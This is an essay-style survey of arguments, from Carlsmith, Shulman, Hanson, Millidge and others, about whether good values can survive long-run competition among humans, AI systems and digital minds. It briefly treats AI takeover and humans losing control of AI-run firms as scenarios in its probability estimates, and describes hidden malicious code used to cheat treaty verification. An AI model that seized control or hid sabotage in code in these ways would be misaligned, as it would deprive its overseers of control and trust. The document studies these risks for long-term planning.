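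Carlsmith complains that people often confuse this problem with the failure of good agents to keep up. He thinks Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, for example, doesn't separate the two clearly enough. Everyone in such a race, like the herders with their shared field, would gain from an agreement to stop. Reaching one may be very difficult, but at least nobody wants the race to continue. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that future technology will help people make agreements that others can trust.

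Agreements are less useful against a rival that wants what everyone else is trying to avoid. Carlsmith's main example is a rival with power-maximising values, which treat growth and the use of resources as ends in themselves. He calls such values "locust-like", though he came to regret the label during the talk because it makes them sound like pests. A paperclip maker would agree to stop burning galaxies because it needs them for paperclips, but a power maximiser would refuse because it wants to burn them. It might also enjoy building weapons, which would force its neighbours to build them too.

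This depends on what the power maximiser values. If it wants to control as many resources as possible in the long run, it has the same reason as a paperclip maker not to waste them, and it might well accept a truce. Only a rival that values burning resources, or speed, for its own sake has nothing to gain from one. Such values seem stranger than a simple love of power, but Carlsmith worries that competition might gradually produce them. Someone who wants growth for its own sake doesn't have to keep in mind what it is for, so they may pursue it slightly more single-mindedly than someone who sees it as a means.

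### Strategies that good agents can't copy

Carlsmith lists several other ways good values could be a handicap. The most familiar is moral constraints. Someone who refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that relies on lying and stealing. Even people who think any act can be right if its results are good enough face a similar problem. If the most competitive strategy involves a great deal of suffering, for example, using it would do some of the harm they were trying to prevent. Carlsmith notes that liberal democracies have competed well over the last hundred years or so, but he thinks this is too little experience to show that no crueller system could beat them. People with good values may also have someone vulnerable to protect, such as frail biological humans, which gives their enemies an easy target.

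Another handicap is that preventing value drift slows growth. A civilisation that wants its successors to share its values has to check that they do, while a rival that doesn't care can create new minds without this delay. Suppose that checking reduces growth by a fraction *c* in each generation, and that a fraction *d* of the successors end up with different values anyway. The population with the original values then shrinks by about *c* + *d* per generation relative to a rival that accepts any successor. Perfect checks might reduce growth by 3%, for example, while looser checks reduce it by 0.1% but let 1% of successors drift. The civilisation would keep more successors with its values by using the looser checks, since it would lose 1.1% per generation instead of 3%. But those checks would continually let new values appear, and some of these might spread faster than the original ones.

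Shulman would say that both burdens are tiny for a computer, which can copy its instructions exactly. This is convincing if the instructions are a fixed piece of text, but less so for a mind that has to redesign itself many times to keep up with other minds doing the same. A mind can store its original goals perfectly and still be unsure whether a much more intelligent successor will understand them the same way. Shulman's settlers could perhaps avoid this problem by finishing their research before they set out, but civilisations still competing to invent better minds don't have that option.

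It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than others, which is one reason Crawford worries about fanatics. Agents who don't stop to think may beat those who do. A careful agent may notice that a strategy causes suffering and give it up, while a thoughtless one uses it without asking whether it is wrong, even if it would be horrified to learn that it was.

How much recklessness helps a group depends on who its accidents harm. Suppose that cautious groups grow by 2% a year, and that reckless groups grow by 4% but each have a 1% chance of destroying themselves every year. A single reckless group will almost certainly be gone after 500 years. But if there are thousands of them, their total size still grows by nearly 3% a year, even after counting the groups that destroy themselves. Reckless groups can therefore outgrow cautious ones when there are many of them and their accidents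 harm only themselves. If one group's accident could kill everybody, as with an engineered pandemic, the cautious groups could die along with the reckless ones.

### How large the handicap is in space

Shulman's estimate of a trillionth covers only the resources needed to carry the instructions, not the losses from refusing to burn things that rivals are willing to burn. Carlsmith imagines a power maximiser that reaches a new galaxy and burns it as fast as possible to get to the next one 1% sooner. A civilisation that wouldn't do the same could lose almost everything beyond the first thousand light years.

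The speed of light limits the Locusts' speed advantage but doesn't remove it. If the Eudaimonians already travel at 99.9% of the speed of light, the Locusts can be only about 0.1% faster, however many resources they burn. But that is enough to close a ten-light-year lead after 10,000 light years, which is much less than the width of the Milky Way. The Eudaimonians would have to be within about a billionth of the Locusts' speed to stay ahead all the way to the most distant galaxies.

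So the Eudaimonians would probably have to burn resources too. Shulman accepts that they would at first, but he thinks they would stop earlier. Burning a galaxy is worthwhile only if it gains them more than a galaxy's worth of resources elsewhere, and that gain shrinks as the universe fills up. Nobody who wants to use galaxies has any reason to burn the last ones. If the Eudaimonians burned everything for the first 80% of the way and then stopped, they would still have about half of the space they had settled.

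They might have to burn far less than that. Shulman has also estimated that a probe which surrounded a star with solar collectors could eventually harvest at least 10²⁵ times the energy it used on its journey, so ordinary travel would use up almost none of what the settlers gained. The danger comes from extreme efforts to go slightly faster, such as taking apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that help frontier ships find better routes. Nobody knows yet whether such efforts would add a trillionth to a ship's speed or 1%, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics and engineering involved. One commenter on the talk thought it about 80% likely that resources in space are easier to defend than to take, and so estimated that ignoring power maximisers would lose about 20% of the future's value.

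The case that agents with good values can keep their influence is therefore fairly strong for a race between settlers who start as equals with fully developed technology. It is weaker for the centuries before the race, when groups are still inventing that technology, persuading each other and deciding what their successors will be like. A group that loses most of its influence during those centuries will have few ships to send when the race begins.

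### Advantages of having good values

The strategy-stealing assumption could also fail in favour of good agents. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to test good values against the rival most likely to beat them. A rival might have moral constraints of its own, or something fragile to protect. Agents with good values only have to outcompete the rivals they actually face, and rivals with some of the worst values may never emerge.

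People may be unwilling to build pure power maximisers. Shulman points out that the first ships would take enormous resources to launch, and that few people would be excited by ships that only make more ships. People are more likely to fund something they will value, but that might not be general happiness. They could instead send copies of themselves to enjoy private paradises, and one of Shulman's readers worried that some people would fill these with suffering minds for entertainment.

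Patience can also be an advantage at the start of a race. Suppose a reckless civilisation launches its ships immediately, while a careful one spends another thousand years on research and then launches ships that are 1% faster. The careful civilisation will overtake the reckless one after about 100,000 light years, roughly the width of our galaxy, and will reach nearly all other galaxies first. This works only if the reckless civilisation doesn't improve its own ships in the meantime or attack before the careful one leaves.

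Agents who want resources for some further purpose can also agree not to fight each other and spend what they save on expansion, while power maximisers that enjoy conflict will waste resources fighting one another. This favours paperclip makers as much as altruists, but it means the most aggressive values aren't always the most competitive.

Beren Millidge, in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (2025), observes that human values came out of fierce competition. If selection always destroyed such values, it would be hard to explain how we got them. This is a good reason to doubt that competition must remove everything people care about, but it doesn't show that the same values would win among digital minds, which would compete under very different conditions.

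The values most likely to survive are those that help agents deal with others who can help or harm them. Tomasik expects cooperation among the powerful to persist and even grow, because it makes them more successful, but is much less sure that compassion for those who have nothing to offer in return will last. Competition could produce a civilisation whose members are scrupulously fair to each other but don't care at all what happens to animals such as chickens.

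## What could stop competition from deciding the future

Good values wouldn't have to win the competition if something stopped it. Assadi finds it hard to see what could stop it except a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong defensive advantage, where holding resources is much easier than taking them. Any of these would make it possible to choose the future, but people could still choose badly or not choose at all.

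### World government

Assadi argues that a world government could forbid practices that help whoever adopts them but make the world worse in the long run. The argument starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the body that successfully claims the sole right to use force within a territory. A world government would have that right over all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space. Suppose that companies staffed by joyless digital workers outcompete all the others. A country that bans such workers loses business to its neighbours, but companies could not escape a world government's ban by moving elsewhere.

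Single cells came before animals, and solitary animals came before wolf packs and ant colonies. Human groups have grown from bands of relatives to ancient Rome and then to superpowers in a single world economy. One could extend this trend toward larger groups and predict a world government, or predict that none will form because no state has ever ruled the whole world.

Countries might form a world government voluntarily, by gradually giving more power to international organisations. Today these organisations can rarely force a country to do anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries that it believes are building weapons, but it can't make them stop. A new ideology might achieve more. Islam had not yet begun in AD 600, when the Persians and the Byzantines would have seemed the likely future rulers of the Middle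 East and North Africa, but Muslims soon ruled both regions.

The other route is conquest. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%. That would be a much larger jump than Britain's. British output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's (from 1/99 of it to 15/85), and the same rise would take a country from 15% to about 76%. That might be enough to conquer the world, but rivals could still put up serious resistance, especially if they had nuclear weapons. Several countries might also speed up at about the same time, so that none pulled far ahead.

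Even a very durable world government might not last long enough. If it survived for a million years and then broke up, it would have ruled for only 0.1% of the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, and its successors could spend the rest competing.

### Agreements without a government

Competitors can sometimes restrain themselves without a higher authority. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of fishing licences to avoid running out of fish. They divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that they didn't interfere with each other, and assigned them by drawing lots. Every day each fisher moved on by one spot, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably fairly easy because the fisher whose turn it was would notice anyone in the wrong spot. The political economist Elinor Ostrom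 used cases like this to show that people can look after a shared resource without a government or private owners. Countries have done something similar with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rival powers have more to fight over than the fishers did. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why even rational countries go to war. War destroys things that both sides want, so they would do better to work out who would probably win and divide what they are disputing accordingly. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would leave each of them 10 worse off. If they agree that the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the weaker one can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both should therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70.

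Private information can leave two countries with no way to split a territory that both prefer to war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, and each country has secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 70%. After subtracting its losses from fighting, each expects 60 from a war, but they can't both get 60 from a peaceful split. They could correct their estimates by revealing their weapons, but a secret weapon may be useless once the enemy knows about it. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing information that would help someone plan one.

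Two countries that hide nothing from each other still have a commitment problem, because neither can guarantee how it will act later. Suppose the stronger country accepts 60, and the extra territory raises its chance of winning a later war over the whole to 80%. It can then expect 70 from fighting, so its neighbour will have to settle for 30 or less. The neighbour can expect 30 from fighting today, so it has no reason to accept the peaceful split.

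Technology might help with both problems. Cryptography might let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else, and reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader was bluffing. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But they would then have to trust the robots. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious code in innocent-looking programs, had contestants write software that would help a country cheat at nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked like normal software for a warhead detector, but it could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes.

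Some people expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and rewrite themselves to keep their promises. Assadi isn't convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own code hardly better than people understand their own brains. Greater wealth might also make agreement easier, since people who have plenty gain less from taking more. But this depends on how quickly people feel they have enough, and competition could favour people who never feel that way.

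Agreements also have to cover every important kind of competition. Countries that stopped racing to build weapons might still race to settle space or to design cleverer successors.

### Defensive advantage

A group that nobody can conquer can opt out of competition without anyone else's agreement. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach remote places such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. The islanders could therefore ignore farming, and some still live by hunting and gathering.

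Defensive advantages on Earth have tended not to last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives the examples of castles and trenches, which new weapons eventually overcame. But it suggests that settlers in space might hold their star systems indefinitely if defence is still easier than attack once there is nothing left to invent. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also carry groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

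Beren Millidge, who is not a physicist, argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that known physics favours the defender. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with an imagined war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy, 2.5 million light years apart. The attackers might build a laser of 10³⁵ watts, which could blow up a planet like Earth in about a millisecond. But their targeting information would be 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit a star, which moves predictably, but would almost certainly miss a small habitat that kept changing course at random.

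The attackers could also launch projectiles that steer towards their targets. At 90% of the speed of light, though, a projectile would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defenders would only have to push it slightly off course. Invasion ships would also have to stop. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that they would have to carry fuel for braking, which the attackers would have to accelerate too. If braking took nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship, the attackers would have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived.

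*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an online critique of Millidge's essay, raises nine objections. The largest is that the essay gets the spreading of laser beams wrong by a factor of about ten billion. The critique accepts that the essay's main conclusion may still hold. The spreading of light may even help the defender, since hitting an Earth-sized target with visible light from that distance would take a mirror, or an array of mirrors, about a million kilometres across.

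A more serious limitation is that the argument is about mature civilisations in separate galaxies. Rivals within one galaxy could be much closer together. The same projectile, launched from four light years away (roughly the distance to the nearest star), would give the defenders only about five months' warning. Defence would also protect only the values the first settlers had by the time they arrived. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, the race to get there decides whose values will be safe, and may already have changed them.

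Safety could also limit how people live. Wiblin advises defenders to take their stars apart and spread out in billions of moving habitats. A civilisation that preferred to live on planets around a sun couldn't do that safely, so its rivals would shape its way of life even if they never attacked.

### A lower bound

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three of these safeguards are missing, it must be at least as likely as their all being missing. Assadi uses this to calculate a lower bound:

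P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who sets these probabilities at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 multiplies them to get 0.18, and so has to consider an evolutionary future at least 18% likely. Other choices give very different results.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound |
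|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

If the three probabilities are equal, the bound falls below 1% when each is below about 0.215, the cube root of 0.01. Someone who is about 79% sure of each safeguard, given that the others have failed, therefore gets a bound below 1%. Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a set of very confident beliefs, which is a little too strong if it means that each belief must be extreme.

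The probabilities also depend on each other. Conquering the world is easier when attack is easier than defence, so if nobody ever forms a world government, that is some evidence of a defensive advantage. Someone who thinks a lasting defensive advantage is 50% likely overall should perhaps use less than 0.5 for the last factor. But a safeguard that appears and then collapses shouldn't count, which makes all three factors larger.

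The premise that an evolutionary future is certain without these safeguards is doubtful. Settlers who sent ships straight to distant stars might go through too few generations for selection to change them much. Agents with good values might keep up with their rivals, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies. If an evolutionary future is only 70% likely when all the safeguards are missing, the bound in the example falls from 18% to about 13%. The probability could still be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and do nothing about competition.

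These figures apply only if humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to AI before an evolutionary future can begin, so Assadi multiplies them by one minus the probability of such a catastrophe. If that probability is 20%, the 18% in the example becomes 0.18 × 0.8 = 14.4%. This adjustment treats every AI takeover as an alternative to an evolutionary future, but many AI systems could take over and keep competing, in which case none of them would choose the future either.

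### The choice transition

Stopping uncontrolled competition once might be enough, if it could be prevented from starting again. *The Choice Transition* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D., 2024) describes this possibility. Ten billion years ago, physics would have best explained what was happening in the universe. Ten million years ago, biological evolution would have explained life on Earth, and ten thousand years ago the explanation might have been culture and the spread of ideas. Each of these forces led to the next without foresight. Early culture had nearly as little foresight as evolution. For example, people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

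People are much better at planning a building than at planning the next fifty years of international politics, so markets, arms races and other forces that nobody chose still do much to shape the world. *The Choice Transition* suggests that "deliberate steering" could take over from them. This is acting on preferences about the world as a whole, with enough foresight to anticipate how future forces will interact. Evolution couldn't stop culture from overtaking it, but agents who saw a new force coming could block it or decide to let it grow. Once dominant, such agents might stay dominant forever.

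To stop competition from deciding the future, agents would need to be powerful, understand how new forces arise, care a lot about the long term, and coordinate well enough to carry out their plans. Nobody comes close to this on a global scale today. The agents could be a dictator, a well-informed democracy, or many groups that still disagreed about a great deal. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D. think the transition to a future decided by such agents will very likely happen at some point.

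The longer the transition stays possible, the more likely it is to happen eventually. With a constant chance of 1% per century, it would have about a 95% chance of happening within 30,000 years. But if the chance started at 1% and halved every century, for example because settlers were spreading too far apart to coordinate, the total could never exceed 2%. A late transition might also fail to produce a chosen future in Assadi's sense, because competition could already have changed what whoever did the steering cared about, as with the voters who had come to care only about work.

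AI could make the transition easier. Two governments could get around the problem of private information by creating a temporary AI, showing it their secrets, letting it work out a fair deal and then deleting it. But AI-run companies might compete so efficiently that anyone who spent resources on broader goals would lose influence. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D. tend to think that these companies would still be working for someone, and that their owners could eventually agree to restrain them, though this is less reassuring if the owners have lost control by then.

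### Keeping the same values

People can't keep the future on a chosen course if their goals keep changing. Human institutions drift because leaders die, their successors want different things, and written instructions always leave something out. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could prevent this drift. They think it could preserve detailed values perfectly and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

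An AI doesn't age, so it doesn't need a successor. Its goals are stored as digital data, which computers can copy exactly and repair. Suppose each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks, and at each check a computer resets every bit to the value most copies have. With three copies, a bit comes out wrong only if it has flipped in at least two of them, which has a probability of about three in a million. With nine copies, it has to flip in at least five, and the probability falls to about one in eight trillion.

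An AI that can enforce a world government's constitution could also enforce a treaty between countries. Forethought's essay describes two countries that give all their military and police robots the goal of enforcing a treaty between them. Neither country could then break the treaty, which would solve the commitment problem. But each would have to understand the other's AI systems well enough to be sure of their goals. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, suggests how hard that might be.

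Rulers wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. They might first secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure it for another twenty, and use those to secure it for forty more. The essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 90% chance of success, the rulers would have about a 17% chance of completing the 17 steps needed to last 1.3 million years. If the risk of failure started at 10% and halved with every step, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

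According to *Persistent Path-Dependence*, events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that last this long. The paper estimates that the variance in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. But lock-in would give humanity a chosen future only if some group of humans decided what goals the AI systems have, as Assadi notes.

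### Whether values can escape competition

Exact copying may not preserve the values of minds that have to keep redesigning themselves to compete. If the values of 1% of a civilisation's successors drifted in each generation, only about 37% would still have the original values after 100 generations, even if the new values gave no advantage. If some did give an advantage, the share would be smaller. Competition could then keep shaping values indefinitely, because the most successful agents would be those that didn't insist on copying themselves exactly.

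Human history shows some signs of this. The governments that try hardest to control what their citizens think are not the most powerful today. Britain lost its American colonies, but the country they became has helped spread Britain's language and many of its legal ideas around the world. These examples are only suggestive, since no government has ever been able to copy its officials or inspect their minds.

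Competitive pressure should be greatest where there is most to gain from moving fast. Unclaimed territory goes to whoever takes it first, and a completely new kind of mind is hard to check because nobody has experience with it. Keeping the same values should become easier as space fills up and there is less left to invent. So unless somebody stops the competition early, values may become easy to lock in only after competition has had plenty of time to change them.

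A world government with no rivals would have time to check its successors thoroughly, but it might still have competition inside it. A reader of *The Choice Transition* objected that permanent steering would mean controlling every kind of competition forever, including competition within the steering group's own decisions. Learning involves trying things and keeping what works, so a civilisation that still wants to get better at anything leaves room for selection. Government departments compete for budgets, for example, and those that are best at getting money may not best serve the founders' aims. A government that suppressed all such competition might stop learning and decay.

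Today's choices would still matter even if competition continued. Competitors mostly have to adapt to each other, and many different arrangements can be stable, so where a competition starts can affect where it ends. Animals still have features that their ancestors evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. People's present values might leave similar traces in the far future, although no particular value would be certain to survive.

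### Meeting other civilisations

A world government would have no outside rivals until it met another civilisation. Lukas Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem of stopping competition would recur at every such meeting, an issue Assadi leaves aside. The government would have no authority over the other civilisation, so the two would have to reach an agreement or be able to defend themselves. Reaching an agreement would be difficult if each reply took millions of years to arrive.

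Defence looks more promising, at least between galaxies. Wiblin expects the universe to reach a stable state in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. Even a civilisation that only wanted paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading the next one. He makes an exception for attackers whose goal is to destroy another civilisation, not to gain resources.

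Such meetings may be quite likely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates a chance of about 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If the first to arrive can keep what they take, a civilisation that expects to meet others has a reason to expand quickly beforehand. So even a government that had ended all competition among humanity's descendants might feel forced to expand quickly because of alien rivals, which might not exist.

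## How good or bad a future shaped by selection would be

Even if nothing stops competition, the future could be far better than the present, though it probably wouldn't be mostly great if very good futures are as narrow a target as MacAskill and Moorhouse think. Much depends on whether the things we value help whoever has them to compete. Selection will preserve those that do, without anyone trying to, and will tend to remove those that only use up time and energy.

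### What competition could strip away

The best-known pessimistic account is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, named after a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. In one of Alexander's examples, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and have plenty of time for art. They multiply until the island can't feed any more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members starve. After some generations no rat makes art, so none has an advantage over the others, and they are as hungry as ever.

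Alexander thinks competition can eliminate something valuable whenever competitors gain an advantage by giving it up. Those who give it up do better, and the others have to follow or disappear. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the valuable thing is gone. If competition is fierce enough, this continues until nobody can find anything else to give up.

Coordination and the spare wealth of Hanson's dreamtime slow the process down today. Alexander adds that companies also have to please their customers and workers. An Ethiopian coffee plantation will lose American customers if its coffee gets too bad, and it will lose workers if it treats them too badly. But this protection is fragile. If the plantation finds a pesticide that raises its yields but makes customers ill without their knowing why, competition will push it to use the pesticide. If someone invents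 a cheaper coffee-picking robot, the workers' wishes will no longer matter to the business.

Physical limits also protect people, since someone who never rests gets little done. Suppose a worker is awake for 16 hours a day, and output per hour depends on leisure as shown in the second column below. Now suppose a stimulant keeps output at 1 per hour however little the worker rests.

| Hours of leisure | Output per hour worked | Output per day | Output per day with the stimulant |
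|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.89 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 9.8 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Without the stimulant, competition cuts leisure from eight hours to about three and stops there, because workers who rest less than that produce less. Once the stimulant exists, workers with no leisure produce the most. Someone who saw only the period before the stimulant could wrongly conclude that competition protects leisure.

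In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith describes the general worry behind such examples. Two things may be closely correlated in ordinary life, but if they differ at all and a powerful process optimises for only one, they will eventually diverge.

Consciousness may be useful to animals, but selection would stop favouring it if unconscious systems could do the same work with fewer resources, as in the unconscious economy that Bostrom imagines. Pleasure gets animals to eat and mate, but an engineer might find some other way to motivate a mind. Care for the weak is useful to a species whose children are helpless for years, but it may not be useful to digital minds that copy themselves as adults and have no children to raise.

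However, selection removes pointless misery as well as pointless joy. Alexander imagines a country where everyone has to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to disobey. If this country had rivals, it would soon fall behind one whose citizens spent those eight hours working. So the argument is a reason to expect the loss of whatever doesn't help in competition, including many bad things, but not a reason to expect that what remains will be bad.

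The online essay *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that his conclusion changes if people are only 95% selfish. Someone who cares about others 5% as much as about herself will avoid actions that harm them more than 20 times as much as they benefit her, but she will still take actions that do less harm than that. The herders who ruined their shared field each harmed the others about as much as they themselves gained, so this much altruism wouldn't have saved it. Competition may also gradually eliminate the remaining altruism, unless altruism helps people compete.

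### Why competition might preserve good values

Beren Millidge thinks altruism often does help. In his 2025 keynote, he tests Alexander's argument against plankton, which live under conditions at least as harsh as the rats' were. The ocean looks much the same everywhere, and plankton compete fiercely for light and food. Even so, no single best kind has displaced the others, and the sea contains an enormous variety of them. Millidge explains that an organism has only so much energy, so it can't be good at everything, and that each new species creates opportunities for others that feed on it or live alongside it.

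One process that maintains this variety is frequency-dependent selection, in which how well a type does depends on how common it is. Suppose a new kind of plankton grows three percentage points a year faster than its rivals while it is rare. As it spreads, so do the predators and parasites that specialise in it, and they reduce its growth advantage by a tenth of a point for every 1% of the population it makes up. The advantage is gone when it reaches 30%, so it never takes over. Politics can work similarly when weaker powers join forces against whoever is about to dominate them.

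Variety alone doesn't make a future good, since a sea full of different plankton may contain no feelings. Millidge's more important argument is that competition between groups favours whatever holds groups together, because people who work together can usually defeat people who fight alone. Affection and friendship give people allies in hard times. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity help animals to learn. People have built more abstract values, such as justice and honour, on these drives, and societies teach those values because they make cooperation easier.

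On this account, selection produced kindness because kindness was useful, not because early humans had resources to spare. Alexander thinks art and love depend on spare resources. Millidge replies that when selection relaxes, creatures mostly change at random, and random changes are more likely to ruin a trait than improve it.

Cooperation is a good strategy only under certain conditions. One is that the same parties keep dealing with each other. Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5, but the partner will cheat in every later deal, and each will gain only 1 from those deals. If there is a 90% chance of another deal after each one, they can expect ten deals in all. Honesty is then worth 30, and cheating from the start is worth 5 + 9 = 14. If the chance of another deal is only 20%, they can expect 1.25 deals, so honesty is worth 3.75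 and cheating 5.25. The traders also have to remember who cheated them, and it helps if they can warn others.

Millidge adds that the parties need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, and ways to communicate and to punish cheating. They also have to be unable to calculate everything. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't reliably tell when they would get away with breaking them, and a mind that could tell wouldn't need the rules.

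AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some could be far more powerful than others, although Millidge points out that even the strongest may be weaker than everybody else combined. An AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have less to trade than two people who each want many things. AI systems might also be able to read each other's minds so well that cheating becomes impossible. They would then cooperate better than people do, but they might have no need for trust or loyalty.

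Groups of AI systems might merge into much larger minds. Empires stop growing partly because a ruler has to rely on generals who may rebel and officials who may keep the taxes. An AI could send out copies of itself instead. Millidge hopes that a merged mind would have fairly attractive values, because others would join it only if it offered them something they cared about. He compares this to the spread of liberalism in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But a growing mind would have to attract only those whose help it needed, and it might not need humans.

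Commenters on the published talk made a similar objection. One said that companies have identities and reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. This commenter argued that people easily drop habits that are no longer useful, as when they change how they walk in high heels, and that AI systems that cooperated only out of habit could drop their allies just as easily, even without being superintelligent.

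Millidge largely accepted this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in humans, but doesn't always, and that AI systems might cooperate without including humans or having values we would recognise as good. Pessimists still have to explain why the next round of competition would be worse than the one that produced us. A fairly good explanation is that humans evolved among others of similar strength whom they met repeatedly. Another commenter mentioned how humans have treated other species, which couldn't bargain with or punish them.

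### A world of power maximisers

Carlsmith considers a harsher case, in which selection constantly favours agents who want power and growth for their own sake. He thinks the common assumption that such a world would be worthless may be too bleak. Power maximisers would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. Their world might also have the variety of an ecosystem, unlike a universe of identical paperclips.

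Competitors might never settle on a single best strategy. Carlsmith notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water and a gorilla beats a shark on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no overall winner for the others to copy. But one member of his audience suggested that a simple self-copying blight, released in each new galaxy, might be more efficient than anything intelligent. Carlsmith accepted that this was possible, though he thought competitors would eventually have to be smart if they kept facing other smart competitors.

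Carlsmith asks how closely each thing we value is tied to power. Consciousness is the most promising candidate. Power maximisers need to be able to model themselves and reflect on their own thoughts, so they will be conscious if every intelligent agent with those abilities is, but nobody knows whether that is true. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, although it might be connected with getting what one wants. He also doubts that beauty is tied to power, since missiles work well without being especially beautiful. Cooperation would probably survive, but people who cooperate with their equals are often unkind to the weak.

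If consciousness survives, the future could be better or worse than if it doesn't. Suppose that a world of power maximisers is worth nothing if nobody in it feels anything, 10 if its inhabitants enjoy their lives, and −10 if they suffer. If consciousness has a 50% chance of surviving, and enjoyment and suffering are then equally likely, the expected value is zero, the same as for a world certain to be unconscious. Someone who thinks that enjoyment is three times as likely as suffering gets 0.5 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10) = 2.5. An optimist therefore needs a reason to expect that conscious minds would enjoy their lives, as well as the hope that consciousness comes with intelligence.

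Carlsmith's view is in between. He thinks that a world of power maximisers might be all right, and compares it to nature, which people already disagree about. But he finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would be terrible, and thinks this is reason enough not to simply let it happen. He also thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint. He rejects the idea that power is good in itself, an idea that would make the question trivial. He is also unconvinced by the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as an advance towards God.

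### Life at subsistence

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes what a competitive future might be like to live in. An "em" is a digital copy of a human brain. If a company needs a thousand programmers, it can hire one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. With an unlimited supply of workers, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em on a computer. According to the book's website, ems work most of the time, and most are temporary copies that are deleted after they finish a short task.

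This kind of poverty is unlike human poverty. Ems lack time, but they don't get hungry or ill, and they can live in virtual palaces for almost nothing. Peter McCluskey's review, also called *The Age of Em* (2016), describes most of them as comfortable. A commenter below it, apparently Hanson, guesses that a typical em earns about 10% more than subsistence. Such an em could work about 9% less and still pay for its computer.

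Employers might also get around ems' need for rest. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2016) of Hanson's book, imagines an em that is always on holiday. Every morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers constant holidays and starts the day cheerfully, but at any moment about 99.9% of the company's ems are at work. Whether this is pleasant depends on how much a happy memory improves a day of hard work.

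Hanson doesn't consider this future a dystopia. He accepts that people who reject it may be true to their own values, but asks them first to look at it as a typical em would and learn what ems enjoy and take pride in. Our own lives would have shocked many farmers, and farmers' lives would have shocked many foragers. Most ems would also be copies of people who like working hard.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argues that Hanson undermines much of his book by expecting employers to copy only a tiny number of carefully chosen people. Hanson often predicts how ems will behave from how humans behave, but Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and never complain. Most ems would then be very different from ordinary people. Caplan adds that Hanson's attempts to reassure readers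 keep having the opposite effect.

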